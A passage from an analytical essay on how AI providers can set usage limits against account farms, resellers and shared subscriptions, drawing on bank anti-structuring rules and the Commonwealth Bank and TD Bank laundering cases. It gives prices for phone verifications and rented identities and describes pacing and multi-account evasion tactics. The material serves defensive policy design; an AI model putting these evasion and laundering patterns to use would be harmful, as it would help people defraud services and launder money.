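Lowering the limit restricts every heavy user every day, while raising the price of an account mostly affects people who need many accounts. An honest customer who pays $5 for an account, keeps it for two years and makes 100 requests a day pays less than a hundredth of a cent per request for the account. The evader in the example pays about 36 times as much per request, because the provider closes their accounts after 20 days. An honest customer who makes only five requests a day over the same two years pays little more than half the evader's price per request.

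Faster detection harms honest customers only when it closes their accounts by mistake, but some mistakes will happen, and a firm whose software stops working because of a false positive suffers more than one that has to wait until tomorrow for its next 50 requests. Making accounts harder to get also affects honest people. Providers rarely charge for opening an account, so this usually means adding an identity check or some other obstacle, which a few honest people will be unable or unwilling to get past.

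### When a lower limit does nothing

The formula assumes that an evader uses each account's full allowance. If the evader leaves most of each allowance unused, a lower limit may add nothing to the cost.

The formula also assumes that the provider closes accounts after a certain time, however heavily people use them. But detection may depend on use, because every request gives the provider more evidence. Suppose the provider typically recognises a bad account after 2,000 requests. With a limit of 100 a day, the account lasts 20 days. With a limit of 50, it lasts 40 days and still makes 2,000 requests, so the added cost per request stays at a quarter of a cent. The lower limit still has some value because it slows the operator down.

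For this reason, a provider should measure how many requests a bad account makes before it closes. That number can replace *c* × *L* in the formula, so the provider doesn't have to assume values for the limit or the account's life. The accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba averaged about 1,150 exchanges each. At a hypothetical price of $5 per account, buying them would have added about 0.4 cents to the cost of each exchange.

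Giving some customers higher limits also gives evaders a reason to pose as those customers. As American companies tighten their controls, resellers have begun to set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States and sign enterprise agreements through them, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). A shell company costs far more than an ordinary account but may get a far higher allowance. If it costs $5,000, may make 100,000 requests a day and lasts 20 days, the added cost is once again a quarter of a cent per request. Evaders will look for the tier with the cheapest requests, so a provider that gives one tier a thousand times the allowance of another needs to make it about a thousand times as expensive to obtain fraudulently.

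The formula leaves out one cost to the evader. Proxies that move a customer between accounts often lose the customer's cached input, as Qian points out, so the next account has to process it again at full price. For a coding assistant, with its long inputs, that could cost much more than the account. The formula may therefore understate the cost of evading a limit that forces a change of accounts in the middle of a task.

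### What a verified account costs

The $5 in the example is invented, but researchers have measured part of the real price. Many online services text a code to new users to check that they have a phone number, and a large market sells numbers that can receive these codes. A University of Cambridge team tracks the prices daily for more than 500 platforms in every country. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan.

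Other summaries of the work give slightly different figures. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025) puts the typical price below 30 cents, while the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* puts it at around 50 cents. The index weights its averages by how many verifications sellers have in stock, so it measures asking prices rather than what buyers pay. OpenAI is among the platforms it covers, but the averages above include all kinds of services, from dating apps to banks.

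An asking price also omits the cost of failed attempts. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded only 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. If a buyer paid 26 cents for every attempt, each working account would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and 29 cents from the second. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the type of phone number. Many platforms have learned to block virtual numbers, which businesses can buy by the thousand, but a number on a physical SIM card is hard to distinguish from an ordinary customer's. A platform that blocks virtual numbers can raise the price of fake accounts without requiring anything new from most honest users, but it can't raise that price above the price of a number that works.

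The Japanese and Australian prices are the best evidence that rules can make accounts more expensive. The researchers attribute them to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID requirements. They think high prices probably suppress malicious activity, though they did not measure this directly. But a global service gets little benefit from Japan's rules if it also accepts British numbers at 10 cents. The researchers found a sign of this in prices before elections. In the month before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. They found no link with elections for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can easily be used in another.

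Phone checks cost evaders even less if a service rarely requires them. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that new ChatGPT users no longer need to verify a phone number, although developers must do so before they get their first API key. According to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*, one number can verify three accounts. At the average American price, that would cut the cost to about 9 cents per account, if the seller lets the buyer keep the number long enough to verify all three.

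A working account usually takes more than a phone number. It may also need an email address, a way to pay, an internet connection in a permitted country and sometimes a verified identity. There is no good public price for all of these together. As a rough guide to the cost of borrowing a real person's identity, Qian cites a black market where iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya, made for the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, sold for under $30 each.

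Putting 10 cents and $30 into the example gives a 300-fold range, from 0.005 cents to 1.5 cents per request. No provider could change its limit nearly that much, since dividing 100 requests a day by 300 would leave one request every three days. How hard it is to obtain an account therefore matters far more to an evader than whether the limit is 50 or 100.

Qian doubts that obstacles work for long. Every control that AI companies have added, from phone checks to live selfies, has led people to sell ways around it, and those sellers compete to make them cheap. This competition seems to have limits, since phone verification in Japan still costs almost 50 times as much as in Britain. Qian's doubt and the Japanese prices can be consistent if a determined buyer can nearly always get an account but sometimes has to pay a lot for it.

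### Free credit, stolen accounts and shared plans

Some accounts are worth more than they cost to create because they come with free credit. Qian lists the $5 of credit that Anthropic gives new accounts among the sources of cheap access in China. If an account costs 50 cents to create, that credit leaves its creator $4.50 ahead. At the token prices used above, the credit covers only 40 to 106 distillation exchanges, so it may be gone within a day. Lowering the daily limit would only make it last a little longer. To remove the gain, the provider would have to reduce the credit or make accounts harder to create.

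The formula fails in a different way for stolen accounts. When an API key is stolen, the victim pays for the requests as well as the account. Accounts opened with stolen cards cost the operator almost nothing, as Qian notes, although nobody knows how much of the market they supply. Raising the price of accounts won't help much against thieves, but closing accounts quickly will, because a thief who loses a key has to steal another.

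Shared subscriptions are probably harder to deal with, because someone has paid for them legitimately. Resellers buy Anthropic's $200-a-month Max plan and divide its allowance among several customers by the hour. Dozens of people may share one plan, according to a South Korean column (안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*). In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter guesses that a subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays less than a tenth of the metered price.

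If the guess is right, a $200 plan provides at least $2,000 of use. A reseller who sells all of it at 10% of the official price recovers the $200, and one who sells it at 30% takes in $600. If the provider closes the account after ten days without a refund, and the reseller has been able to sell only a third of the month's allowance, the reseller has to charge 30% of the official price to recover the $200. If the provider closes it after three days, the reseller has to charge the full official price. Halving the plan's allowance would raise the break-even price only from 10% to 20%, and would take half the allowance away from every honest subscriber who uses it.

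### Why resold access is so cheap

Resellers charge far less than the official price. They would have to charge more than that price if they paid it for every request and also had to keep buying accounts because of usage limits. Qian found that relay customers in China usually pay one yuan, about 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens, and puts the general discount at 70% to 90%. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and the South Korean column give similar figures, but both draw on Qian's work, so they are not independent measurements.

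Usage limits do not make access more expensive for these buyers than for honest customers, because any cost the limits add is smaller than what resellers save through free credit, shared plans and stolen cards. But the limits may still keep the resale price up. Without the cap on subscriptions, it might fall to almost nothing.

Part of the discount may also be fake. Somebody who pays 10% of the price of Claude Opus but receives a cheaper model has not evaded a usage limit at a 90% discount. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to leading models and tested three of them in depth. They compared answers from 24 endpoints, each one model sold by one service, with the known characteristics of different models. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On a test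 of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. A poor score alone does not prove that a reseller swapped the model, and the tests did not include Claude.

Swapping is unlikely to explain the whole discount, though. If a reseller secretly sent half of all requests to a model that cost a tenth as much, its average cost would fall by 45%. To cut its average cost by 90%, it would have to swap every request, and customers who use Claude for difficult programming would probably notice.

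Some resellers may not need to profit from selling access, because they can keep their customers' requests and the answers and sell them as training data. In May, Qian had found developers who said the real profit came from this data, but could not confirm that resellers were selling it systematically. By September, Anthropic had found proxy networks that did sell it. It also found that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A company that wants the exchanges can sell access at a loss, and may keep doing so even if accounts become much more expensive.

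Uren expects the market to adjust to anything short of an outright ban. He is probably right that it will survive, since the South Korean column describes separate businesses that replace banned accounts within 24 hours. But enforcement could still raise prices, and providers can check that from the outside. If Anthropic began closing shared plans within three days and the resale price stayed at 10%, resellers would have to be getting most of their supply elsewhere, substituting other models, or making their money from the data. If the price rose to 50%, the closures would be working.

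## Choosing whose use is added together

A usage limit applies separately to each unit it counts, such as an API key, an account, a payment card, a device, an organisation or a person. Anyone who can easily get a second unit can therefore double their allowance.

Suppose a firm registers one organisation on an AI service, gives five employees an account each and creates four API keys in every account. A daily limit of 100 requests allows the firm 2,000 requests a day if it applies to each key, 500 if it applies to each account and 100 if it applies to the whole organisation.

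| Unit | What an evader needs for another allowance | Honest users who may suffer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API key | Another key, usually free and instant | Hardly anyone |
| Account | Another email address, perhaps a phone number | People who share an account |
| Payment card | Another card | Relatives or colleagues who share a card |
| Device or internet address | Another device or connection | People in one office or university |
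| Organisation | Another registration, perhaps a shell company | Large organisations with one shared allowance |
| Person | Somebody else's identity | People who cannot or will not prove who they are |

A limit per key does little against misuse because an evader can make new keys for free. A limit per person would be the most effective, but the service would have to find out who its users are.

The unit also affects how high the limit has to be. An organisation might be one consultant or a company with 50,000 employees. If every organisation had the allowance a large company needs, a fraudster who registered a one-person organisation would get it too. Anthropic partly avoids this by starting new organisations on low tiers.

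A service can count use by several units at once. With limits of 100 requests a day per account and 300 per payment card, ten accounts on one card can make 300 requests a day between them instead of 1,000. The evader then needs a new card for every three accounts.

### Who counts as one person at a bank

American cash reporting rules add transactions together by person, and the aggregation rule in the eCFR covers both the person who brings the cash and the person whose cash it is. In an example from FinCEN, someone deposits $5,000 into their own account and $6,000 into their employer's. The bank has to add the deposits together, for a total of $11,000, because the same person made both.

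In an example from the same FinCEN guidance, an employee of Company A deposits $6,000 and an employee of Company B deposits $5,000, each for their own company. Neither deposit is over $10,000. But the bank knows that the companies have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds, so it treats both deposits as made for one person and reports them.

FinCEN tells banks to presume that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner, unless the facts suggest otherwise. For example, the same staff might work for both companies, or one might repeatedly pay the other's bills. Because of this presumption, a bank doesn't add together the transactions of a restaurant and an unrelated garage just because one person owns both. But the bank also treats a launderer's companies as separate until it learns more.

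The rule depends heavily on what the bank knows. FinCEN's *When a customer has established bank accounts for each of several establishments* (1989) defines knowledge as what the bank's staff know or what its existing systems allow it to add up. The ruling's example is a food company that pays cash into several accounts on one day. A bank with a system that adds across accounts must report $39,000, but if it has no such system and different people made the deposits at different times, it reports $30,000 and leaves out a $9,000 deposit. That gives a bank some reason not to build such a system, although its duty to look for suspicious transactions is a reason to build one.

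AI providers have the same problem. A provider's terms may allow each person only one account, but if its software counts each account's requests separately, the limit in practice applies to each account rather than each person.

### Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

An Australian case shows how much the choice of unit can matter. In May 2012 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them immediately, with no daily limit. Depositors could use the bank's own cards or another bank's, and could send the money abroad at once.

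Commonwealth Bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) includes a statement of facts about the bank's deposit machines, which the bank and the regulator, AUSTRAC, agreed for the court. The first five machines took A$868,825 in their first month. By May 2017 there were 805, which took about A$1.7 billion that month. The bank had evidence by July 2015 that criminal syndicates were laundering several million dollars through the machines. In December 2015, AUSTRAC warned banks that anonymous deposits without daily limits were a "significant vulnerability". Commonwealth Bank kept relying on its monitoring, and in July 2016 it rated the remaining risk as low, partly because the monitoring was producing reports of suspicious transactions.

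In November 2017, after AUSTRAC had sued, the bank introduced a limit of A$20,000 a day on the cash that each of its own cards could be used to pay into personal accounts. The limit did not apply to other banks' cards or to business accounts, and nothing restricted how many cards people could use or how much one account could receive. In April 2018 the bank replaced it with a limit of A$10,000 a day on what each account could receive through the machines, whichever cards people used. Some businesses kept higher limits, such as shops that would otherwise have had to hold large amounts of cash outside branch hours.

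Before November 2017, a launderer could therefore deposit A$100,000 in a day with one card and one account. Under the November limit, the launderer needed five of the bank's cards, or one card from another bank. From April 2018, the launderer needed ten accounts. Counting accounts instead of cards mattered more than halving the limit from A$20,000 to A$10,000, because a launderer could have got around a limit of A$10,000 per card with ten of the bank's cards, or one from another bank.

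Opening ten accounts was feasible. Two members of one syndicate had used false identification to open 29. Under the April limit, those accounts together could still have received A$290,000 a day.

In the agreed statement, Commonwealth Bank accepted that introducing daily limits earlier would have disrupted laundering by drug syndicates. This is useful evidence that a limit can hinder criminals who are able to get round it, but it is an admission in a legal settlement and includes no estimate of how much money the limits would have stopped. The bank agreed to pay a A$700 million penalty for this delay and its other failures.

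One of those failures, though easily mistaken for structuring, came from a coding error. The bank filed 53,506 reports late, covering deposits that AUSTRAC valued at about A$625 million. Each deposit was for A$10,000 or more, so the depositors had not kept them below the reporting threshold. In November 2012 the bank gave some machine deposits a new transaction code to remove an error message in its online banking, but did not add the code to the program that produced the reports. For almost three years it missed about 95% of the reportable deposits made through the machines.

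Structuring also took place at the bank, which admitted failing to report "obvious and very specific patterns of structuring", in part because staff wrongly thought they could skip a report if they had reported similar behaviour within the previous three months. But changing the threshold would not have fixed the coding error. An AI provider could make the same kind of mistake by launching a new app whose requests its usage counter does not recognise.

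### The depositor missing from the reports

Da Ying Sze laundered money through TD Bank in the United States and got past its reporting system without splitting his deposits. Between January 2018 and February 2021, he and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank's branches in five states. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), a charging document against the bank's parent company, explains how he got past the system.

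Sze deposited cash in accounts that belonged to other people, or to shell companies in their names, and quickly moved it out by wire transfer and bank cheque. He gave bank staff more than $57,000 in gift cards so that they would keep helping him. On 21 July 2020 a surveillance camera photographed him making a $372,000 cash transaction in a Manhattan branch while the account holder sat in the background and took no part. He made another cash transaction, for $290,000, at a different branch that day.

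The bank did file CTRs, but 564 of them did not name Sze as the person making the transaction. These reports covered about $413 million, an average of roughly $732,000 each, or 73 times the threshold. A bank must record both who carries out a transaction and whose account it is for. TD's system filled in the account holder's details automatically, and staff regularly did not add those of the person making the transaction. The report on the $372,000 listed the account holders as acting for themselves.

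The government therefore received the correct amounts under the wrong names. A search of its database for Sze would have found very few of his transactions. Tellers could see who was making the deposits, and several complained about him to their superiors, but that information did not get into the reports. TD's automated monitoring, whose rules had barely changed in years, did not make up for the omission.

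Another group at TD Bank used debit cards on about thirty accounts to withdraw money at cash machines in Colombia. Bank policy allowed 15 cards per business account, but the group obtained as many as 46 for a single account and moved 40 to 50 times the daily withdrawal limit for a personal account. The similarity of those numbers suggests that the bank applied a separate limit to each card rather than one limit to the whole account. If so, even if the bank had strictly enforced its card policy, the group would still have had 15 separate limits per account.

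### One party posing as many

Sze's borrowed accounts, the syndicate's false identities and the account farms on AI services are all examples of what computer scientists call the Sybil problem, in which one party poses as many to get the shares of many. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman said to have multiple personalities.

Identity checks can help a service recognise somebody who has already signed up under another name. Two people with false documents held the 29 accounts at Commonwealth Bank, so comparing customers' faces might have revealed that the same two people kept coming back. Checks do much less to show who uses an account afterwards. Sze's account holders lent him their names, and a live selfie would not have exposed the arrangement, because the real account holders, one of whom came to the branch, could have taken it themselves.

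A rented identity is therefore harder to detect at sign-up than a stolen one. Someone who has stolen only a picture of a passport should fail a check that requires the physical document and a live selfie, if the check works as intended. But some TD branches accepted screenshots and photocopies of Venezuelan passports from the group that withdrew money in Colombia, and the group reused the same passports for several accounts.

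Even a check that people can evade raises the price of an account. Corrupt employees at TD Bank charged between $50 and $2,500 to open one. If a fraudulent AI account made 2,000 requests before the provider closed it, those prices would add between 2.5 cents and $1.25 to the cost of each request. Bank accounts are worth more to criminals than AI accounts, so a fraudulent AI account would probably cost less. But the bank prices are far above the average 26 cents for an American phone verification, which shows only that somebody controls a number for a few minutes.

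### Identity checks on AI services

OpenAI has a rule that comes close to counting people. Under its *API Organization Verification*, one person may verify only one account or organisation, and may lose access for trying to verify more. The rule was looser in April 2025, when OpenAI let each identity document verify one organisation every 90 days (Singh, 2025).

The present rule raises costs for an evader who rents identities. If an identity costs $30 and its owner cooperates for a year, the evader could have used it to verify about four organisations under the old rule, at $7.50 each. Under the present rule, each organisation needs a different person and costs $30. If each organisation makes 2,000 requests, the cost per request rises from about 0.4 cents to 1.5 cents.

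OpenAI's rule is also stricter than the American treatment of companies with a common owner. Someone who runs two unrelated businesses can personally verify only one of them and needs a colleague to verify the other. But the rule applies only to the models, products and programmes for which OpenAI asks for identity verification, so an evader who uses only the others may never be checked.

Anthropic began asking some consumers for a government identity document and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities, or during routine integrity and safety checks. Anthropic accepts only physical documents, so the screenshots that worked at TD Bank should fail. An organisation must also give its legal name, address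 and registration number. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not say in this guide how many accounts one person may verify. If it checks only that a document is genuine, one person could verify several accounts with the same passport.

Selective checks can concentrate on the accounts that evaders want most. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it said people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. In October, it expanded a programme that lets organisations use its models for security work the models otherwise block. Every applicant must pass verification (Avis, 2026, *Papers at the Front Door*).

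Avis doubts that identity checks would have helped in a recent case in which a hacker used Claude Code, among other tools, against South Korean banks. Investigators found the suspect because he had left his own files open on the internet, and she argues that a register of AI users would have done no better. That is a fair point about catching one careless person, but the main way identity checks can help enforce a limit is by making the five-hundredth account expensive, even if the provider never learns who is behind it.

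A registration number proves that a company exists, but not who controls it, so a shell company can pass this check. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has barred any entity controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations in an unsupported region, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic called this a clarification of its existing policy.

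The policy's test is for who may use Claude, but a provider could also use it to decide whose use to add together. Five companies with one controlling owner would then share one allowance. The provider would have to find out who owned them, which is difficult when the owner uses nominees as Sze did. It would also need exceptions for honest groups whose companies work independently. For ordinary customers, it seems sensible to start with FinCEN's presumption that companies are separate until there is evidence that they operate as one. For very large allowances, the provider could reasonably ask the companies to show that they are separate.

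### Customers behind an account

Resellers make it harder to choose whose use to add together, because one account may serve many people and one customer's requests may pass through many accounts. In the cash rule's terms, the reseller makes each request on behalf of somebody else. A limit on the reseller's account restricts all its customers together, but any of them can still go to another reseller.

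Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required approval for services that give other people direct access to its models, which helps it identify some resellers. An app that uses a model only for its own features does not need approval on that ground, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). A studio with twenty fraudulent dating apps could therefore fall outside the approval rule, though OpenAI's other policies would still apply.

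When a reseller's customers share one API key, OpenAI sees a single caller and can act only against the whole key. DoNews' Chinese article *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) describes an optional identifier for each end user, which the reseller attaches to that user's requests so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning their names. OpenAI could then block one abusive customer without blocking the rest. In principle, it could also give each customer a separate limit.

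However, the labels are reliable only if the reseller is honest. A reseller could help a large customer get past a limit of 100 requests a day by giving that customer thirty labels. TD Bank's reports had the same weakness, since the government relied on the bank to name the person at the counter. A provider could cap the reseller's total as well as each label's, so that inventing customers would not get the reseller past its own cap. Resellers that use farmed accounts are unlikely to ask for approval or to supply truthful labels, so OpenAI still has to treat them as a Sybil problem.

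### What identity checks cost honest users

Anthropic's privacy policy may require a user to provide a scan of a passport or driving licence, a selfie and a "facial geometry template", according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The template is a set of measurements from which software can recognise a face. If it leaks, users can't change their face as they would a password. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the policy had raised concerns about biometric data.

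An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for example to consider an appeal, but says it does not copy them to its own systems or train models on them. This protects users by keeping the images apart from the record of what they have asked Claude. But the arrangement also puts many people's documents in one place, and the Government Accountability Office has called the concentration of identity data with such companies a systemic concern, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

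Counting people requires some loss of privacy, because a provider can't discover that a new customer has already verified another account unless somebody keeps information about the earlier check. Document numbers reveal less than faces, but they are less reliable for spotting repeat customers. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards, so a person with all three could pass as three people if the system compared only the numbers. A provider that deletes everything after each check protects its customers' privacy better but cannot stop the same person from verifying another account.

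Other people lose access because of identity checks. Anthropic does not accept digital or temporary paper identity cards, and some people have no other kind of identification. Nobody can manually override OpenAI's verification results, and the company does not explain individual decisions. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on the company's forum, a user complains that they passed the document check but were then refused access to advanced models, with no explanation or second try.

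Several Russian passport holders lost their Claude accounts after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). One was a paying subscriber who lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Nobody has established that nationality was the reason, and Anthropic's published rules do not ban Russian citizens. But a subscriber who receives no explanation cannot tell whether the company made a mistake or applied a policy, or know what to correct.

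Checking fewer people reduces these harms. If 1% of honest users failed the check, a service with ten million honest users would shut out 100,000 people by checking them all, but only 500 by checking 50,000. Anthropic has not disclosed what share of its users it checks. A spokesperson told reporters in June that the new policy concerned a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that it was meant to let them appeal. The company's guide describes other occasions for checks, including routine ones, so users have little idea how likely they are to face one.

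A provider can also let people who fail or refuse the check keep a small allowance. OpenAI similarly lets applicants who fail verification keep the access they already have. This seems much better than excluding them, but the allowance has to be small enough that unverified accounts don't become the cheaper way to get requests. Suppose an unverified account costs an evader 10 cents and allows 10 requests a day, while a verified one costs $30 and allows 1,000, and both last 20 days. Requests through unverified accounts then cost an extra 0.05 cents each, compared with 0.15 cents through verified ones. An evader who wants a million requests would ignore the verified accounts and buy 5,000 unverified ones for $500.

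To remove that advantage, the provider would have to cut the unverified allowance to about three requests a day or raise the price of an unverified account to 30 cents. Blocking virtual phone numbers might raise the price that much without requiring passports. The provider might instead accept the advantage, because an evader with 5,000 accounts has far more to manage than one with 50 and gives the provider many more chances to notice what the accounts have in common.

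## Choosing time windows and speed checks

After deciding whose use to add together, a provider has to decide how far back to count it, a period engineers call a window. A misuser who paces the work stays under the limit in every window, so the provider's choice of windows determines how slowly the misuser has to work.

### Fixed, sliding and decaying windows

A fixed window is a counter that resets to zero at set times, such as the start of each hour. It is simple to run, but Guan (2026) notes in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* that it allows double the limit around a reset. Under a limit of 100 an hour, a user can send 100 requests at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:00. The business day in the American cash-reporting rule is also a fixed window.

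The window can also start with the user's first message, which is how Anthropic described the five-hour sessions on its Max subscription in 2025. Someone who sends one message at 9:00 a.m. and starts working at 1:30 p.m. therefore has most of one allowance left to use before 2:00 and a full one after that.

A sliding window has no reset. At each request, the service counts the requests made in the hour before it. The exact version must store the time of every request. By Guan's figures, that takes 800 megabytes for a million users with a limit of 100 requests each, compared with 16 megabytes for fixed windows. A limit of 10,000 requests a month for the same users would take 80 gigabytes, which is not much for a company that runs large language models.

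Services with far more traffic can estimate the count instead. Desgats explains in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* that Cloudflare keeps only two numbers per user. In his example, a user made 42 requests in the previous minute and has made 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three-quarters of the previous minute still falls within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under a limit of 50. When Cloudflare checked 400 million requests, the method had wrongly allowed or refused 0.003% of them.

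In a decaying window, old requests count for less and less instead of dropping out all at once. With a half-life of *h* hours, a request made *t* hours ago counts as 2^(−*t*/*h*). If the half-life is one hour, a user who sends 100 requests at noon has a score of 100 then, 50 at one o'clock and 25 at two. A user who steadily sends *r* requests an hour settles at a score of *r* × *h* / ln 2, or about 1.44 × *r* with a one-hour half-life. If the maximum score is 100, that user can keep up 69 requests an hour.

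| Window, with a limit of 100 | Most requests in two minutes | Most requests in any 24 hours | Steady hourly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, one hour | 200 | 2,500 | 100 |
| Sliding, one hour | 100 | 2,400 | 100 |
| Decaying, half-life of one hour | 102 | about 1,760 | 69 |

The three windows treat bursts differently, but a patient user gets past all of them. Even the decaying window only slows that user by about a third, and the provider could have achieved the same slowdown by lowering the limit.

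A slower kind of decay is more effective against pacing. *Improved Algorithms for Time Decay Streams* (2019) cites earlier work which found that sliding windows and half-lives discount old data too quickly for some purposes, and suggested polynomial decay instead. In its simplest form, a request made *t* hours ago counts as 1/*t*. A user who sends 99 requests every hour then has a score of about 374 after a day and 709 after thirty days, and the score keeps rising. With a half-life of one hour, it would level off within the first day. Alongside the hourly limit, a provider could set a maximum score of 500, which a program running nonstop at that rate would reach after 88 hours, but a person who worked at the same rate for a single day would not.

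### Adding a daily limit to an hourly one

Most providers deal with pacing more simply, by adding a second limit with a longer window. A program that sends 99 requests every hour stays within a limit of 100 an hour and makes 2,376 requests a day. A daily limit of 500 would block 79% of them. To keep running all day, the program would have to slow to about 20 requests an hour, which is no more than a moderately busy person might send.

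The daily limit also stops some honest users who never reach the hourly one:

| User | Requests a day without the daily limit | When the daily limit stops them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuser's program, 99 an hour day and night | 2,376 | After about 5 hours |
| Office worker, 60 an hour for 8 hours | 480 | Never |
| Programmer near a deadline, 90 an hour for 10 hours | 900 | After about 5½ hours |
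| Student sorting 1,000 survey answers, 99 an hour | 1,000 | After about 5 hours, finishing the next day |
| Shop's customer-service assistant, 40 an hour day and night | 960 | After 12½ hours, every day |

The student loses a single day. The shop is much worse off, because its assistant stops working at half past twelve every afternoon even though it never uses half of its hourly allowance. Its steady use around the clock also looks a lot like the misuser's. The provider would have to offer the shop a higher tier and then make sure misusers could not get it cheaply.

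A weekly limit of 3,500 would suit the programmer better, since he or she could send 900 requests on each of three days and 200 on the other two. The misuser's program would have the same weekly total as under the daily limit, but could use it all in about 35 hours. The weekly limit is therefore better if the provider mainly cares about the total, and the daily limit is better if the provider needs time to react.

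Neither does much against someone with more accounts. Five accounts limited to 500 requests a day each can make 2,500 in total, slightly more than the single account could make before. If accounts cost $5 and last 20 days, as in the earlier example, the daily limit raises the added cost per request from about 0.01 to 0.05 cents.

In August 2025, Anthropic added a weekly limit alongside its five-hour limit. It told VentureBeat that some customers were sharing accounts and reselling access, and told subscribers that others were running Claude around the clock. Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* (2025) reports that one person had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the models on a $200 subscription, and that the company expected the new limit to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

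Most customers on the Max 20x plan could expect 24 to 40 hours a week of Opus 4, then Anthropic's strongest model, and 240 to 480 hours of the smaller Sonnet 4. The Opus allowance covered a working week at most. A week has only 168 hours, so on those figures somebody could still run one Sonnet session day and night, and the Sonnet limit restricted only people who ran several at once. Anthropic still combines a five-hour window with a seven-day window. Its guide for government customers describes the first as a limit on short bursts and the second as a limit on the whole week.

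Limits over shorter periods can catch even more people. In March 2026, Anthropic made the five-hour allowance run out faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time and left the weekly limits unchanged. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee said about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. People with fixed working hours cannot easily avoid such a limit, but a misuser can program requests to wait until 11 a.m.

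Users also find it hard to plan around two windows at once. In *Pro Plan usage limits*, a post on Google's developer forum, a paying subscriber complains of being locked out for seven days after two days of what they call normal use. They knew about the five-hour limit and thought it reasonable, but the week-long wait surprised them. We can't tell from one complaint how common this is, but a clear display of both allowances would presumably have prevented the surprise.

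### Slow structuring at a bank

Banks apply a fixed aggregation rule to transactions within one business day and rely on judgement over longer periods. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) says that a bank must have systems that can find deposits spread over several business days to avoid a currency transaction report, although the aggregation rule does not cover them.

FinCEN told banks to fit their monitoring to their own products, locations and customers, and said the systems cannot be "one size fits all". It did not set a number of days. A fixed window of, say, 30 days would be more convenient for banks, but a launderer could read the rule and get around it by waiting 31 days.

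An AI provider could do the same by automatically refusing requests that exceed an hourly or daily limit, and using the monthly total only to choose which accounts somebody should look at. The program that sends 99 requests an hour makes about 71,000 in 30 days, and the shop's assistant makes 28,800. If the provider reviewed every account above 50,000, it would review the program's account but not the shop's. An honest customer above 50,000 would have to explain their use but would not be cut off.

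Slow structuring can last for years. In a case from AUSTRAC, an Australian retailer structured more than A$2.5 million in cash over five years. He made 28 deposits of A$9,500 into his personal credit card account, often two on the same day, and regular deposits into his bank account. This averages about A$9,600 a week, or roughly one deposit just below the A$10,000 threshold, which could easily have been a shop's weekly takings.

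A much larger transaction exposed him. He went to a bank to put more than A$1 million in cash and a cheque for A$570,000 into a term deposit, and told the staff that he had stockpiled the money from his business to avoid tax. The bank filed a suspicious matter report, which set off AUSTRAC's automated monitoring, and AUSTRAC passed the report to the police. AUSTRAC then looked back through his records and found the structured deposits. A court convicted him of structuring, fined him A$7,000 and ordered him to pay a penalty of more than A$1 million.

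AUSTRAC also says that banks' threshold reports showed cash deposits of more than A$2.5 million over the five years. Deposits below the threshold do not produce those reports, so either the two totals cover at least partly different money or one of them is imprecise. Either way, the case suggests that a long record is most useful once something else has drawn attention to a customer. His weekly deposits were unremarkable for a shop, and they became evidence only when investigators could compare them with the rest of his activity.

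### Velocity checks on card payments

Card fraud is usually much faster. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), a survey of the research, reports that frauds tend to come in bursts of several payments. A thief has reason to hurry because the owner may cancel the card. Merchants and card companies therefore use velocity checks, which count events such as payment attempts for each card, device or address over a period.

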